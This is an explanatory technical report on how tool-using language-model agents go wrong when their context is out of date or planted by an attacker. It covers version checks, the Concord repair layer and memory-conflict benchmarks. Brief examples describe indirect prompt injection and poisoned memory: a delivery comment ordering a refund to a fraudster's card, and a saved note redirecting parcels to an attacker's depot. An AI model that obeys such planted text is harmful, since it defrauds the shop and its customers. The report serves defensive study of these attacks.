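# Stale and poisoned context in tool-using language-model agents

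## What an agent knows, and how that knowledge goes wrong

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. At each step, the model calls a tool by name, such as a program that opens a file or searches the web. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Anthropic's engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* similarly defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". People use agents to write software, do research and deal with customers, sometimes for hours at a stretch.

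An agent knows the things it works on only through text, such as files it has opened, web pages, database records, messages, and its own earlier notes. The context is all the text that the model receives when it produces its next step. Context is stale if it was correct when recorded but no longer matches the source it describes. It is poisoned if it contains instructions or false data that someone planted to mislead the agent. In both cases, a capable model can reason soundly and still do the wrong thing because the fault is in the text it reasons from.

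### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and most agents work in much the same way. Suppose an agent manages orders for a small online shop, and the owner asks it whether a 60-euro order qualifies for free shipping. The shop keeps the rule in a settings file.

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt. The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool (read a file, look up an order, issue a refund) and the owner's question.
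2. The harness sends the prompt to the model as a sequence of tokens, numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. The model generates further tokens in reply.
3. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here the model requests the settings file. It cannot open the file itself, so the harness does, and finds a line that sets the free-shipping threshold to 100.
4. The harness appends the request and the returned text to the end of the prompt. The returned text is an observation, a record of what a tool returned at one moment.
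5. The harness sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model. The model may call another tool. In this case it has what it needs and answers that the order does not qualify.

If the owner asks another question, the harness adds it at the end and leaves everything before it in place. The model retains nothing between calls, so Codex sends the entire history again each time.

Bolin explains that Codex deliberately adds new text at the end of the prompt, keeping the old prompt as an exact prefix, so that the provider can reuse the computation it has already done on that prefix. If an early passage were edited, the provider would have to redo the computation from that point on. So when the working directory changes in the middle of a conversation, Codex appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message as it was. This is sensible engineering, but it means that superseded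 text normally stays in the context, and the model has to work out which of two passages still holds.

### Windows, sessions and memory

The loop cannot keep lengthening the prompt forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, including the model's own output. Bolin points out that an agent might use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined real runs of agents on systems such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that tool observations made up the largest share of the accumulated context and kept growing as the run went on. An agent that has worked for a few hours is therefore reasoning mainly from records of how things were earlier. When the window fills, the harness makes room, for instance by compaction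 (replacing long context with a shorter summary) or masking (replacing old observations with a short placeholder).

A session is one continuous run of an agent, with one growing context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted service for long-running agents, instead uses "session" to mean the complete log of events, which the service stores outside the context window. The harness can fetch old events from this log and decide which of them the model receives. An observation that has dropped out of the context may therefore still exist in the log, and the agent can recover it if the harness offers a way.

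Memory is text that the agent or its harness stores outside the context and brings back later, often in another session. It can be as simple as a file of notes. Anthropic's guide describes Claude playing a Pokémon game over thousands of steps. The agent kept tallies, maps and notes on tactics, and after each context reset it read the notes and carried on. The shop agent might note that a certain customer always collects her parcels in person. Such a note is often further from its source than an observation is, because it contains the agent's conclusion without the record that led to it.

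### How tools connect

The shop agent's tools for payments, parcels and stock may come from several companies. Developers usually connect them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as an open standard to replace custom connections for each data source. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of MCP's development kits at more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year.

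MCP divides the work between a host (the application that runs the agent), servers (programs that offer tools and data) and clients (components inside the host, each of which connects to one server). According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation history stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read it. This is good for privacy, but it also means that the stock database cannot detect that a figure it supplied this morning is still in an agent's context, or correct it there. A host can subscribe to notices that a resource has changed, but the host determines how to handle the old text.

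The standard provides for some information about freshness. Since July 2026, responses that list a server's tools or return a resource have carried a lifetime, the period for which the client may reuse them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The announcement does not mention the results of ordinary tool calls, but the tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification lets servers attach a modification time to these results as an optional annotation. The same page requires servers to sanitise their outputs by removing or neutralising suspect parts, and recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. One check it describes compares a result with a declared format. This can establish that a price is a number, but not that the price is correct or current.

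An agent can find out that a value in its context is stale when it uses that value in a call. MCP keeps no session of its own, so when an agent opens a shopping basket, the server returns an identifier that the model must keep in its context and supply with every later call. If the basket has expired, the specification advises the server to return an error message that gives the reason, so that the model can open a new one. An agent that answers from an old free-shipping threshold gets no such error, because it makes no further call.

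### One sequence of text

A model reads the developer's instructions, the owner's question, the settings file and a stranger's delivery comment as one long sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers use special tags to divide this sequence into roles, such as system, user and tool, each of which implies a degree of authority. The model should treat text with the tool tag as information, not as instructions. But the tags are only more tokens in the same sequence, and Ye and colleagues found that models tend to judge where a passage comes from by how it sounds rather than by its tag, which explains much of why planted instructions work.

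Role tags are even less help with time, because they carry no date. A threshold that the agent read at nine in the morning looks the same at four in the afternoon unless the tool or the harness recorded the time next to it. The order of the passages gives the model some help, because later text generally records later events, but it doesn't show how long ago an event happened or what has changed outside since. A harness can add provenance, a record of where a piece of text came from and when, but the basic loop doesn't require it. So the model has no guarantee that a passage is current or that its author was entitled to give orders.

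### Stale and poisoned, exactly

The free-shipping question comes from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026). Liu and colleagues gave an agent a small shop project and let it read a threshold of 100. They then lowered the threshold to 50 in the file, outside the agent's view, and asked about an order of 60. The agent answered that the order did not qualify, although it did under the new threshold. They describe observations as snapshots rather than live views, and call an observation stale if it remains in the context when rereading its source would return something different.

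A passage is stale when its source has changed and the two no longer match, so inspecting the passage alone won't reveal the problem. Staleness also differs from age, since a shipping rule that the agent read two years ago may still hold, while a stock count from ten seconds ago may not. Some of the literature uses the word more loosely. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) uses "stale observation" for any observation outside a window of recent turns, whether or not its source has changed. In this report, such an observation is old but not necessarily stale. Notes and summaries can also become stale in the strict sense, because the facts they describe can change.

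Whether context is poisoned depends on who put the text there and why. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Its entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes an adversary who manipulates an agent's context to change what the agent does. A companion entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, covers content that an adversary leaves where an agent's tools will retrieve it. If that content includes instructions, and the agent encounters them while doing its user's task, the attack is called indirect prompt injection. The content may instead be false information, such as a forged notice with a false bank account number, which is poisoned even though it contains no command to the agent.

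Three other faults look similar. Text may be wrong from the start by accident, because a supplier mistyped a figure or a tool has a bug. It matches its source, so it is not stale, and nobody meant to deceive. Agents are prone to accept such text. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues from 2024 in which agents placed too much trust in tool outputs that looked valid. Text may also be true but irrelevant, like the shop's full returns policy when the question is about postage. Finally, the model may make an error in a calculation or a summary, which then goes back into the context and looks like any other fact at the next step.

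Five cases from the shop show how the classes differ. The last column gives the effect of rereading the source, the most obvious remedy.

| Text in the context | How it came about | Class | Effect of reading the source again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free shipping starts at 100 | The agent read the settings file; the owner later lowered the figure to 50 | Stale | Returns 50 and settles the matter |
| A delivery comment that orders a full refund to a different card | A fraudster typed it into the order form for the agent to find | Poisoned | Returns the same comment |
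| Oak table, 1.2 kg | The supplier meant 12 kg | Honestly wrong | Returns 1.2 kg again |
| 14 lamps left, in the agent's notes | The stock system returned 41; the model swapped the digits | The model's own error | Returns the true count and exposes the slip |
| A note from March: the carrier is on strike, so leave valuable parcels at the Mill Lane depot | An attacker sent this during a real strike and the agent saved it; the strike has ended, and the depot is the attacker's | Stale and poisoned | The carrier's site corrects the news of the strike; the instruction about the depot remains |

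The oak table would belong in a different class if a rival had entered the weight to make the shop lose money on postage. The text would be identical, so an agent could not tell from the number whether the error was deliberate. The difference still matters to whoever defends the shop, because a rival may study the shop's checks and look for a way around them, which a careless supplier does not do.

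The note about the strike is both stale and poisoned. Its report of the strike was true in March but no longer is, and its instruction was hostile from the start. If the strike had been invented, the note would be only poisoned, however old it was, because the report would never have been true. A harness that refreshes outdated facts would fix only the report, which is the harmless part. OWASP, a software-security foundation, ranks memory and context poisoning among its ten main risks for agents. Its post *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) attributes the danger to persistence, because the system keeps treating the attacker's text as trusted long after the attack.

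### Breunig's four failures

Many engineers got their terms for these problems from the writer Drew Breunig, who proposed four kinds of context failure in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (2025). His terms overlap with the ones used here and conflict with them in one place.

Breunig uses "context poisoning" to mean that a hallucination or another error gets into the context, where the model keeps referring to it. His example comes from Google DeepMind's report on its Gemini 2.5 model. While the model was playing Pokémon, false statements about the state of the game got into the agent's list of goals and its summary, and the agent then spent long periods on goals it could not reach. In the terms used here, that is the model's own error written back into its context. MITRE would not list it, because it involves no adversary. The two senses call for different defences,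 so a reader who meets "context poisoning" in a paper or product description has to check which one the author means.

Context distraction occurs when the context grows so long that the model relies on it too heavily and repeats past actions instead of forming a new plan. Context confusion occurs when superfluous material, the true but irrelevant text described above, lowers the quality of the answer. Breunig cites a test in which a small compressed model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed a query when given descriptions of 46 tools but succeeded with 19, although the longer list fitted easily within its context window. The model was weak even for 2025, and Breunig says larger ones were already getting better at ignoring what they do not need.

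The last of the four, context clash, covers passages that contradict one another. Breunig cites a study by researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce, who split the information in each test question across several messages. Scores fell by 39% on average, and the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 98.1 to 64.1. The models had attempted answers before they had all the facts, and their wrong attempts stayed in the context and influenced the final answer. By the definitions here, these are again the model's own errors, which suggests that the four labels mix causes with symptoms.

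Breunig has no separate label for text that has gone out of date. A stale value can produce a clash, but only after the agent rereads the source and has both values in its context, for example a threshold of 100 and a threshold of 50. Until then, the context may contain nothing that contradicts the old value or gives the model a reason to check it again.

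## Observations that no longer match the world

Liu and colleagues also write their definition of a stale observation as a formula. Before step j of a run, the context is

C(j) = (p, a₁, o₁, …, aⱼ₋₁, oⱼ₋₁)

where p is the prompt, each a is a tool call and each o is the observation that the call returned. Let readⱼ(R) stand for the text that a reading of source R would return at step j. An observation oᵢ, which the agent got from R at an earlier step i, is stale at step j under this condition:

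stale(oᵢ, j) ⇔ oᵢ ∈ C(j) and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

So the old text must still be in the context and must differ from what the agent would read from the same source now.

In the free-shipping example, o₁ contains a threshold of 100, but read₂(R) would contain 50, so o₁ is stale at step 2. The shop ships an order free when its total is at least the threshold, so the order of 60 qualifies under the new threshold but not the old one.

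The old threshold produces a wrong answer only for orders from 50 up to just under 100. An order of 120 would have qualified under either threshold, and an order of 30 under neither. Liu and colleagues therefore use a separate term, stale-observation failure, for cases where the agent treats the old text as current and its output contradicts the source. An agent can have stale observations in its context for hours without such a failure, so a run of correct answers is weak evidence that the context is up to date.

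The definition compares an observation with another reading rather than with the actual state of the world. If the shop's database serves reads from a copy that lags behind the original, the agent can reread and get the same outdated figure, so the observation doesn't count as stale. The definition also applies to the whole observation. If the owner corrects a spelling mistake in a comment in the settings file, the agent's copy of the file becomes stale, even though every figure in it is still correct.

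### Lost updates and version checks

Processors and browsers keep local copies, called caches, of recently used memory and web pages. Engineers keep these copies consistent with the originals by giving each one a version, marking it invalid when the original changes (cache invalidation), or sending the new value to every place that holds the old one. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to agents, treating the file or service as the original and the observation in the context as a cached copy. The comparison is limited because the model may already have reasoned from the old copy and written its conclusions further down in the context.

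Stale copies do more damage when the agent writes. Suppose the settings file also contains the period for returns, and a colleague edits the file at the same time as the agent.

1. The agent reads version 7 of the file: threshold 100, returns within 14 days.
2. The colleague lowers the threshold to 50 and saves. The file is now at version 8.
3. The owner asks the agent to extend the returns period to 30 days. The agent writes out the whole file from its context, with a threshold of 100 and returns within 30 days.

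Suppose an agent reads a file at version 7, a colleague changes a threshold in it to 50, and the agent then saves its own edit of the old text. The colleague's change disappears without an error message, which database engineers call a lost update. A version check prevents this by allowing the agent's write only if the file is still at version 7. The colleague's change made it version 8, so the write fails. The agent then rereads the file and saves a new text with both changes, on condition that the file is still at version 8.

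The general method is optimistic concurrency control. Everyone works without waiting for the others, and the system checks for a conflict only when someone writes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) points to the same mechanism in the cloud systems Kubernetes and DynamoDB, and in web requests, where a client can send an "If-Match" condition with the version it last saw. Text editors have a simpler form. *Buffer Modification Time*, a page of GNU's Emacs manual, describes a function that compares a file's modification time on disk with the time Emacs recorded.

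The harness has to check the version and write in one indivisible step. If it checks first and then writes unconditionally, the colleague can save between the two steps, and the agent will overwrite her work even though the check passed. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Zheng and colleagues tested it on a PostgreSQL database by forcing a competing write between the check and the write. Checking first and then writing unconditionally led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as writing with no check. In normal use a competing write would seldom arrive at that instant, so this figure doesn't measure how often the problem causes harm in practice.

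The main alternative is a lock, which makes everyone else wait until the holder has finished. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried locks when it ran many agents on one project. Agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor found that rejecting a write if the state had changed since the agent read it was simpler and more robust, but that deeper coordination problems remained.

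An optimistic check may reject work on which an agent has spent minutes of model time, so *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locks where wasted model calls are a bigger problem than missed collaboration. In its tests with one agent editing a document and another reviewing it, both locks and optimistic checks discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session.

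How much extra work a rejection causes also depends on what the agent receives with it. In STORM, the system that *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes, each file has a counter that goes up with every write. A rejected agent receives the file's current content, the differences since it last read the file, and a list of other files it relied on that have changed. It also gets a short reservation on the file, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

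### Harmless changes

A version number shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters. Zheng and colleagues measured how much useful work a version check blocks because of harmless changes. They took sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or deleting an artifact, and paired changes that made each operation unsafe with changes that did not. One operation promotes a validated snapshot of data to live use. The version number goes up if the validation fails before the promotion, which makes promoting the snapshot unsafe, but it also goes up if someone only updates an audit field, which does not.

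The experiment compared three kinds of check. The broadest blocks the write if anything in the system has changed, and it stopped all 1,600 harmless cases. The second checks only the version of the record the agent had read, and it stopped 80% of them. The third ignores versions and tests the safety conditions (validation passed, policy allows it, not yet promoted), and it stopped none. None of the three let through a write that was unsafe under the conditions the experiment had declared. Across all trials, including those where blocking was right, the operation finished safely 29.0% of the time with the broadest check, 38.1% with the record-version check and 74.4% with the safety-condition check.

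Testing the conditions directly catches only the hazards that someone has written conditions for. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions did not cover, and the check missed all five. A version check catches any change to the record, including changes nobody anticipated. I expect most developers to want a version check where mistakes would be serious, and to test conditions directly where needless refusals are the bigger problem.

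No unsafe write got through when the harness recorded the version number at the time of the read, but 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write when the model had to copy the number into its own request. Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version. The Qwen and Gemma models in the test copied faithfully and stayed at or below 1.1%. All the models tested were small, and larger ones may well copy more reliably, but the harness already has the number and can supply it without error.

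### What coding agents do now

People often change code while an agent is working on it. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, analysed a public collection of real coding sessions and found that users changed the code in 59.0% of them. Not all of these changes would have been to files the agent had already read.

Two widely used tools at first refused any edit to a file that had changed since the agent last read it, and later relaxed this rule. One is the code editor Zed. In November 2025 it adopted Feldman's *Fix stale edits*, which made an agent's edit fail if the file's modification time differed at all from the time recorded at the last read. If the file had unsaved changes, the model received an error message with instructions to stop and ask the user to save them. According to its release notes, Zed has since changed the tool to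 allow edits to a changed file as long as the text to be replaced still matches.

Anthropic's Claude Code has changed in the same way. Finisky's blog post *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* describes how an earlier version checked twice whether a file had changed since the model read it. The first check ran before the user saw a permission request, so that she wouldn't review an edit that was bound to fail. The second ran immediately before the write, because the file could change during the minutes she might take to approve. Cloud-storage and antivirus programs often change a file's modification time without changing its content, so if the times differed and the model had read the whole file, the tool compared the text itself.

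According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude can edit a file that has changed since it was last read if the text to be replaced still occurs in it exactly and unambiguously. The result then includes a note that the file contains other changes. If the text no longer matches, Claude has to read the file again.

So neither tool now rejects an edit just because the file has changed. Matching the text is enough to prevent the lost update above, because an edit that replaces only "14 days" with "30 days" leaves the colleague's threshold of 50 unchanged. A strict version check would have rejected that edit needlessly. Replacing a whole file is riskier. Claude Code has a separate tool for this, and that tool's documented rules concern whether the model has read the file, not whether the file has changed since. In some cases, newer models can overwrite a file they have not read in the session.

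The example in OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, a guide for developers who build their own harness, reads the current file and applies the model's changes without comparing versions. It returns any failure to the model as a message. OpenAI also uses instructions. The prompt in its *Codex Prompting Guide* tells the model not to revert changes it did not make, and to stop and ask the user if it notices unexpected changes, though this second instruction helps only when the model notices them.

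None of these checks on the target file would catch a stale fact from somewhere else. Suppose the agent reads the threshold of 100 in the settings file, and the owner then lowers it to 50. The agent later adds "free shipping from 100" to the shop's help page. The help page has not changed, so the edit matches and goes through with the wrong figure. STORM would reject the edit, because it compares everything the agent has read with the current state of the project before allowing a write.

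### How Concord repairs the context

A check at the moment of writing also doesn't help an agent that only answers a question. Liu and colleagues built Concord for this case. It sits between the harness and the sources and repairs the context itself in three stages.

1. **Registration.** When a tool returns an observation, Concord records which source it came from, which version of that source, which part of it (lines 10 to 20 of a file, say) and where the text stands in the context. It keeps an index in both directions, from each observation to its sources and from each source to the observations that depend on it.
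2. **Detection.** When a source changes, Concord looks up the observations that came from it, including those held by other agents. If the change affects only lines 40 to 45, an observation of lines 10 to 20 remains valid.
3. **Repair.** Concord can refresh the old text by reading the source again, annotate it with a warning, suppress it so that the model no longer receives it, or force the agent to reread the source before it continues.

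The developer chooses among these repairs and can set different rules for different sources. Refreshing everything at once keeps the context most current but requires extra reads.

The version of Concord that Liu and colleagues tested handles local files. Its version number for each file is a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes whenever they do. Concord writes small edits directly into the old observation. An edit counts as small if the passage keeps the same number of tokens and no more than a fifth of them differ (two differing tokens are always allowed), or if the old and new text score at least 0.78 on a measure of similarity. Changing a threshold from 100 to 50 counts as small, so the model's next call would contain the new value. For larger changes, Concord removes the observation and tells the agent to read the file again.

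Codex saves computation by only adding to the end of the prompt, and rewriting old text in place loses that saving. Token counts do not measure the extra computation.

### The 40-task test

To test Concord, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called ConcordBench-Pioneer from 40 questions in HotpotQA, an older set of questions that require facts from more than one document. They saved the documents as files and replaced one or more of the necessary facts with plausible false ones, such as a different year or name. As soon as the agent had read a false sentence, the test software restored the original in the file, so the false version remained only in the agent's context. An answer counted as correct if it matched the original answer. The agent could only search, list and read files, and submit an answer.

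They compared Concord with three simpler arrangements. In the first, the agent got no help. In the second, it got an alert naming the modified file. In the third, it had a tool that showed the old and new text side by side (a diff), and the harness did not accept an answer until the agent had looked at an up-to-date diff. They also ran the models with no file changes to measure performance under ideal conditions. The table gives the share of the 40 tasks each model answered correctly and the total tokens used, in thousands.

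| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50% (590) | 37.5% (409) | 60% (563) |
| Alert | 65% (610) | 57.5% (431) | 77.5% (621) |
| Diff tool | 90% (1,079) | 77.5% (663) | 95% (903) |
| Concord | 100% (503) | 100% (390) | 100% (525) |
| Files never changed | 100% (285) | 100% (220) | 100% (411) |

Across the three models, Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than the diff tool and about 9% fewer than runs in which the agent had no help. It still used about 50% more tokens than runs in which the files never changed.

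Liu and colleagues examined the GLM runs in detail and found that, without help, the agent usually failed by reading the false sentence, forming an answer and repeating it after the file had been corrected. Alerts worked when they led the agent to reread the file. It was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it did so, and in only 6 of the other 22. I find the diff results more surprising, because GLM got nine of the 40 tasks wrong even though the correction was in its context before it answered.

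Tan and colleagues found a related weakness on real programming tasks. While an agent was fixing a bug, their software inserted a small, plausible edit that conflicted with the fix and sent the agent a message about the change from a simulated user. The share of bugs fixed fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models, with losses ranging from 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. The conflicting code remained at the end of 63.3% of the failed runs. These agents knew of the change, so their context was not strictly stale, and some may simply have deferred to the user, which is often right. But the result suggests that telling an agent about a change is not enough unless the agent also inspects and tests the new code.

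Commercial tools already tell the model when files change. AI Productivity, a news site, reported that Claude Code sends the model a diff when a user or another program edits a file. If the diff is too large to include, Claude Code tells the model that the file changed and instructs it to reread the file if it needs the current content. Zed's assistant edit tool similarly tracks which files the model has read and notifies it when the user edits them. Judging by the GLM runs, the instruction to reread is the useful part of the notice.

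Concord succeeded on all 40 tasks, but a true failure rate of up to about 7% would be consistent with that result even if the tasks were a fair sample of real work, which they were not meant to be. Each change came immediately after the agent had read the text, before it could build much on it. Once Concord had replaced the false sentence, the model had nearly the same context as in the runs without changes, where it also scored 100%. The test therefore shows that the repair mechanism works, but it provides little evidence about how models cope with change.

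The scores without help may also be too high, because HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia and the models may have known some of the correct answers from training. An agent without help could do worse on a company's own files, where the model has no such knowledge.

The prototype also detects only changes made through one editing tool, which the test used for every change. If the shop's owner opened the settings file in her own editor and changed 100 to 50, the prototype would miss it. Liu and colleagues note that monitoring the file system more broadly could catch such edits. Concord also does not correct the agent's own conclusions, which is a harder problem. If the agent wrote "orders under 100 pay postage" in its plan before the change, that sentence stays in the context beside an observation that now gives 50.

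### Sources that announce no changes

Changes to files on the agent's own machine are easy to detect because the harness can watch the files. Detecting changes to a supplier's web page or a parcel's status depends on what the outside service offers. Some services send notices of changes, and others at least provide a version number that the harness can check with little overhead.

Where there are no notices, the harness can check for changes at intervals. Claude Code has a monitoring tool that lets the agent poll a build job or listen to a feed of events. According to Anthropic's documentation, each watch ends after five minutes by default and thirty at most, and the agent has to restart it if it still needs it. This suits a job that is about to finish, but it would be a poor way to track every page an agent has read in a day. Polling also misses any change that appears and disappears between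 two checks.

Comparing two readings of a web page does not reliably show whether the page has changed in a way that matters. Many pages include a clock, an advertisement or a visitor count that differs on every visit, so a strict comparison would mark them as stale every time. For most pages, the main model in Claude Code sees only an answer to its question, written by a separate model call that reads the page. Two such answers can differ in wording when the page is the same, or agree when the page has changed in a part the question did not cover. To detect a change reliably, the harness would have to keep the page itself and compare the relevant passages.

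When an agent is about to act, the service can check whether the action still applies. For example, the agent can ask it to cancel an order only if the order has not left the warehouse. This is safe even if the agent's information is old, provided that the service checks the condition and cancels the order in one step. Few services may offer exactly the condition an agent needs. The next best option is for the agent to reread the information just before acting, which leaves less time for it to go out of date but does not rule that out.

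Sometimes the agent's own action makes its context wrong. For example, a refund can go through but the reply gets lost, leaving only an error message in the context. If the agent treats the refund as failed and retries it, the customer is paid twice. Payment services commonly guard against this with an idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends with a request so the service can recognise a repeat and not carry it out again.

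When the agent is only answering a question, the service has no write to check, and the agent has only two options. It can read the source again if it judges that enough time has passed to make this worthwhile, or it can give the figure along with the time it was read. The second option works only if the harness recorded that time.

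## Memories and habits overturned by later change

An agent can update what it knows about a settings file by rereading the file, but the source of a memory is often a person. If a customer tells a shop's agent that she always collects her parcels, the agent may keep that note for a year, and she may never think to correct it if her preference changes. Agents also form habits, such as reusing the exact form of a tool call that worked last week. Both facts and habits can go stale without an attacker, although attackers can also plant memories.

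### Implicit conflict

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces implicit conflict, in which a later message invalidates an earlier belief but nobody says so. In its example, a user tells an assistant that she enjoys riding her bike to work every day and asks what gear to buy. Months later she mentions that she broke her leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. When she then asks for help with her commute, the assistant should not suggest the bike, even though her message about the leg didn't mention cycling.

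The definition has two conditions. Let mₒ be the old message and mₙ the new one. Let a be an attribute of the user (here, how she gets to work), vₒ(a) the value of that attribute that the old message supports, and K general knowledge about the world.

1. mₙ and K together imply ¬vₒ(a), so the old value no longer holds.
2. No message after mₒ, including mₙ itself, explicitly denies vₒ(a), corrects it or marks it as out of date.

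In a Type I conflict, an earlier and a later message concern the same attribute of the user. For example, a user says he lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a Type II conflict, the later message changes one attribute, which undermines a belief about another. For example, a user breaks her leg and can no longer commute the way she usually does. The model has to infer that the injury affects her commute.

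Explicit updates are much easier to handle, because ordinary software can keep the latest value and discard the rest. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) applied such a rule to an existing memory test and answered 94.0% of questions about a single updated fact correctly. When OpenAI's GPT-4o read the same kind of material as one long text, its accuracy fell from 92% on the shortest lists of facts to 60% on the longest. The rule's accuracy was only 66.5% on questions that required a chain of several facts. *TEPA* (2026) also found that keeping the last value was enough for simple updates, where it scored 89.0%, the same as a more elaborate method. But the rule does not help with the cyclist's case, because she never gave a new value for her commute.

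### The STALE test

Chao and colleagues used language models to write 400 pairs of conflicting messages, 200 of each type, about everyday matters such as housing, work and health. Members of the team reviewed and edited the pairs. They put each message in a short conversation and placed both conversations from a pair in a history of 50 sessions, about 150,000 tokens long. They filtered the other sessions so that only the new message could reveal the change.

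For each pair they asked three questions, which makes 1,200 in all:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still commutes by bike.
- A loaded question takes the old fact for granted. Since the user rides a bike every day, can the assistant create a maintenance plan?
- A practical question mentions neither message but depends on the change, such as a request for a commute plan for the week.

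Another language model graded the answers. Its grades matched those of human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and where they differed, the model's grades were usually stricter.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. The table also includes GPT-4o-mini by itself.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | LightMem | CUPMEM |
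|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, direct | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| Type I, loaded | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Type I, practical | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Type II, direct | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
| Type II, loaded | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Type II, practical | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

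Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, recognised the change in Type I conflicts 92% of the time when asked directly, but only 30% of the time when the question presupposed the old fact. So it could usually find the new evidence and draw the right conclusion, but a misleading question often prevented this. Some of the drop may be deference to the user, who normally knows whether she still cycles. However, an answer only had to acknowledge the new situation to pass, so a model could have deferred to her and still mentioned the leg.

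Some of the Type II cases are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, where it has sheltered because dry heat has driven it indoors. That suggests a move to the desert, but the user might be on holiday. Such cases are fairer than they first appear, because an answer to the direct question needed only to recognise that the old fact might no longer hold.

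The scores also depend on the form of the test. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the Type II cases into episodes in which an agent leaves a team, four other agents change the shared state, and the first agent returns. In this form, Gemini 3 Flash with a simple static memory scored 70.3%, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on the original Type II cases. The original test also used models from early 2026 or earlier. The gap between the direct and the loaded questions is therefore more informative than the 55.2%.

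### Evidence that the agent retrieves but does not use

Chao and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on a history of 150,000 tokens with five existing memory systems designed to retrieve only the relevant memories. LightMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 17.8%, but the other four lowered it to between 5.1% and 8.3%.

When the new message arrived, LightMem looked up the three most closely related entries in its memory, and in 60.5% of cases these included the old fact. It marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update, so the old and new facts usually stayed in memory together.

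When asked a question, LightMem retrieved 20 entries. These included the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct and loaded questions and 67.8% of the practical ones. Even when the new evidence was retrieved, the answer was wrong for 56.1% of direct questions, 99.0% of loaded questions and 78.6% of practical ones.

One user had lived in Seattle and later moved to Austin. The system correctly said that the user had moved when asked directly, but it began with advice about Seattle when asked for neighbourhood resources there. The old memory ranked first among the retrieved entries, and the highest-ranked memory about Austin was tenth.

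Retrieval by similarity tends to rank the old entry higher when the question repeats that entry's wording. The old fact ranked first for more than 80% of direct and loaded questions, but for only 25.5% of practical ones. The failure rate on practical questions was still high, so better ranking alone would not be enough to prevent failures.

*StaleBench* (2026) supports this with a test of Mem0, a widely used memory system. With one change to how Mem0 matched questions to memories, the current version of a fact ranked first 97.3% of the time. But the model that read the results answered only 57.3% of questions correctly, fewer than before the change. The five retrieved entries were now contradictory versions of the same fact.

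Chao and colleagues also studied attention, which determines how much weight a model gives earlier tokens when it processes later ones, in two Qwen models. They found little sign that the models connected the new session with the old one before the question came. On practical questions, the models paid relatively more attention to the new session when they answered correctly. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that the model leaves the conflict unresolved until it is asked a question, and that the question's wording can then affect the answer.

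### Settling conflicts when new information arrives

CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, resolves the conflict earlier, when it saves the new information. In the cyclist example, it would work roughly as follows.

1. CUPMEM extracts the change from the new session and files it in a fixed scheme of categories. The broken leg goes under health and mobility.
2. It looks for old entries that the change might affect. It searches the same category, then other categories that a language model expects to be affected, and finally a limited number of entries from everywhere else. An injury could affect transport, so the search reaches the cycling commute.
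3. A language model rules on each old entry. It can keep the entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown. "Unknown" suits the commute, because the user can't cycle but hasn't told the assistant how she gets to work now.
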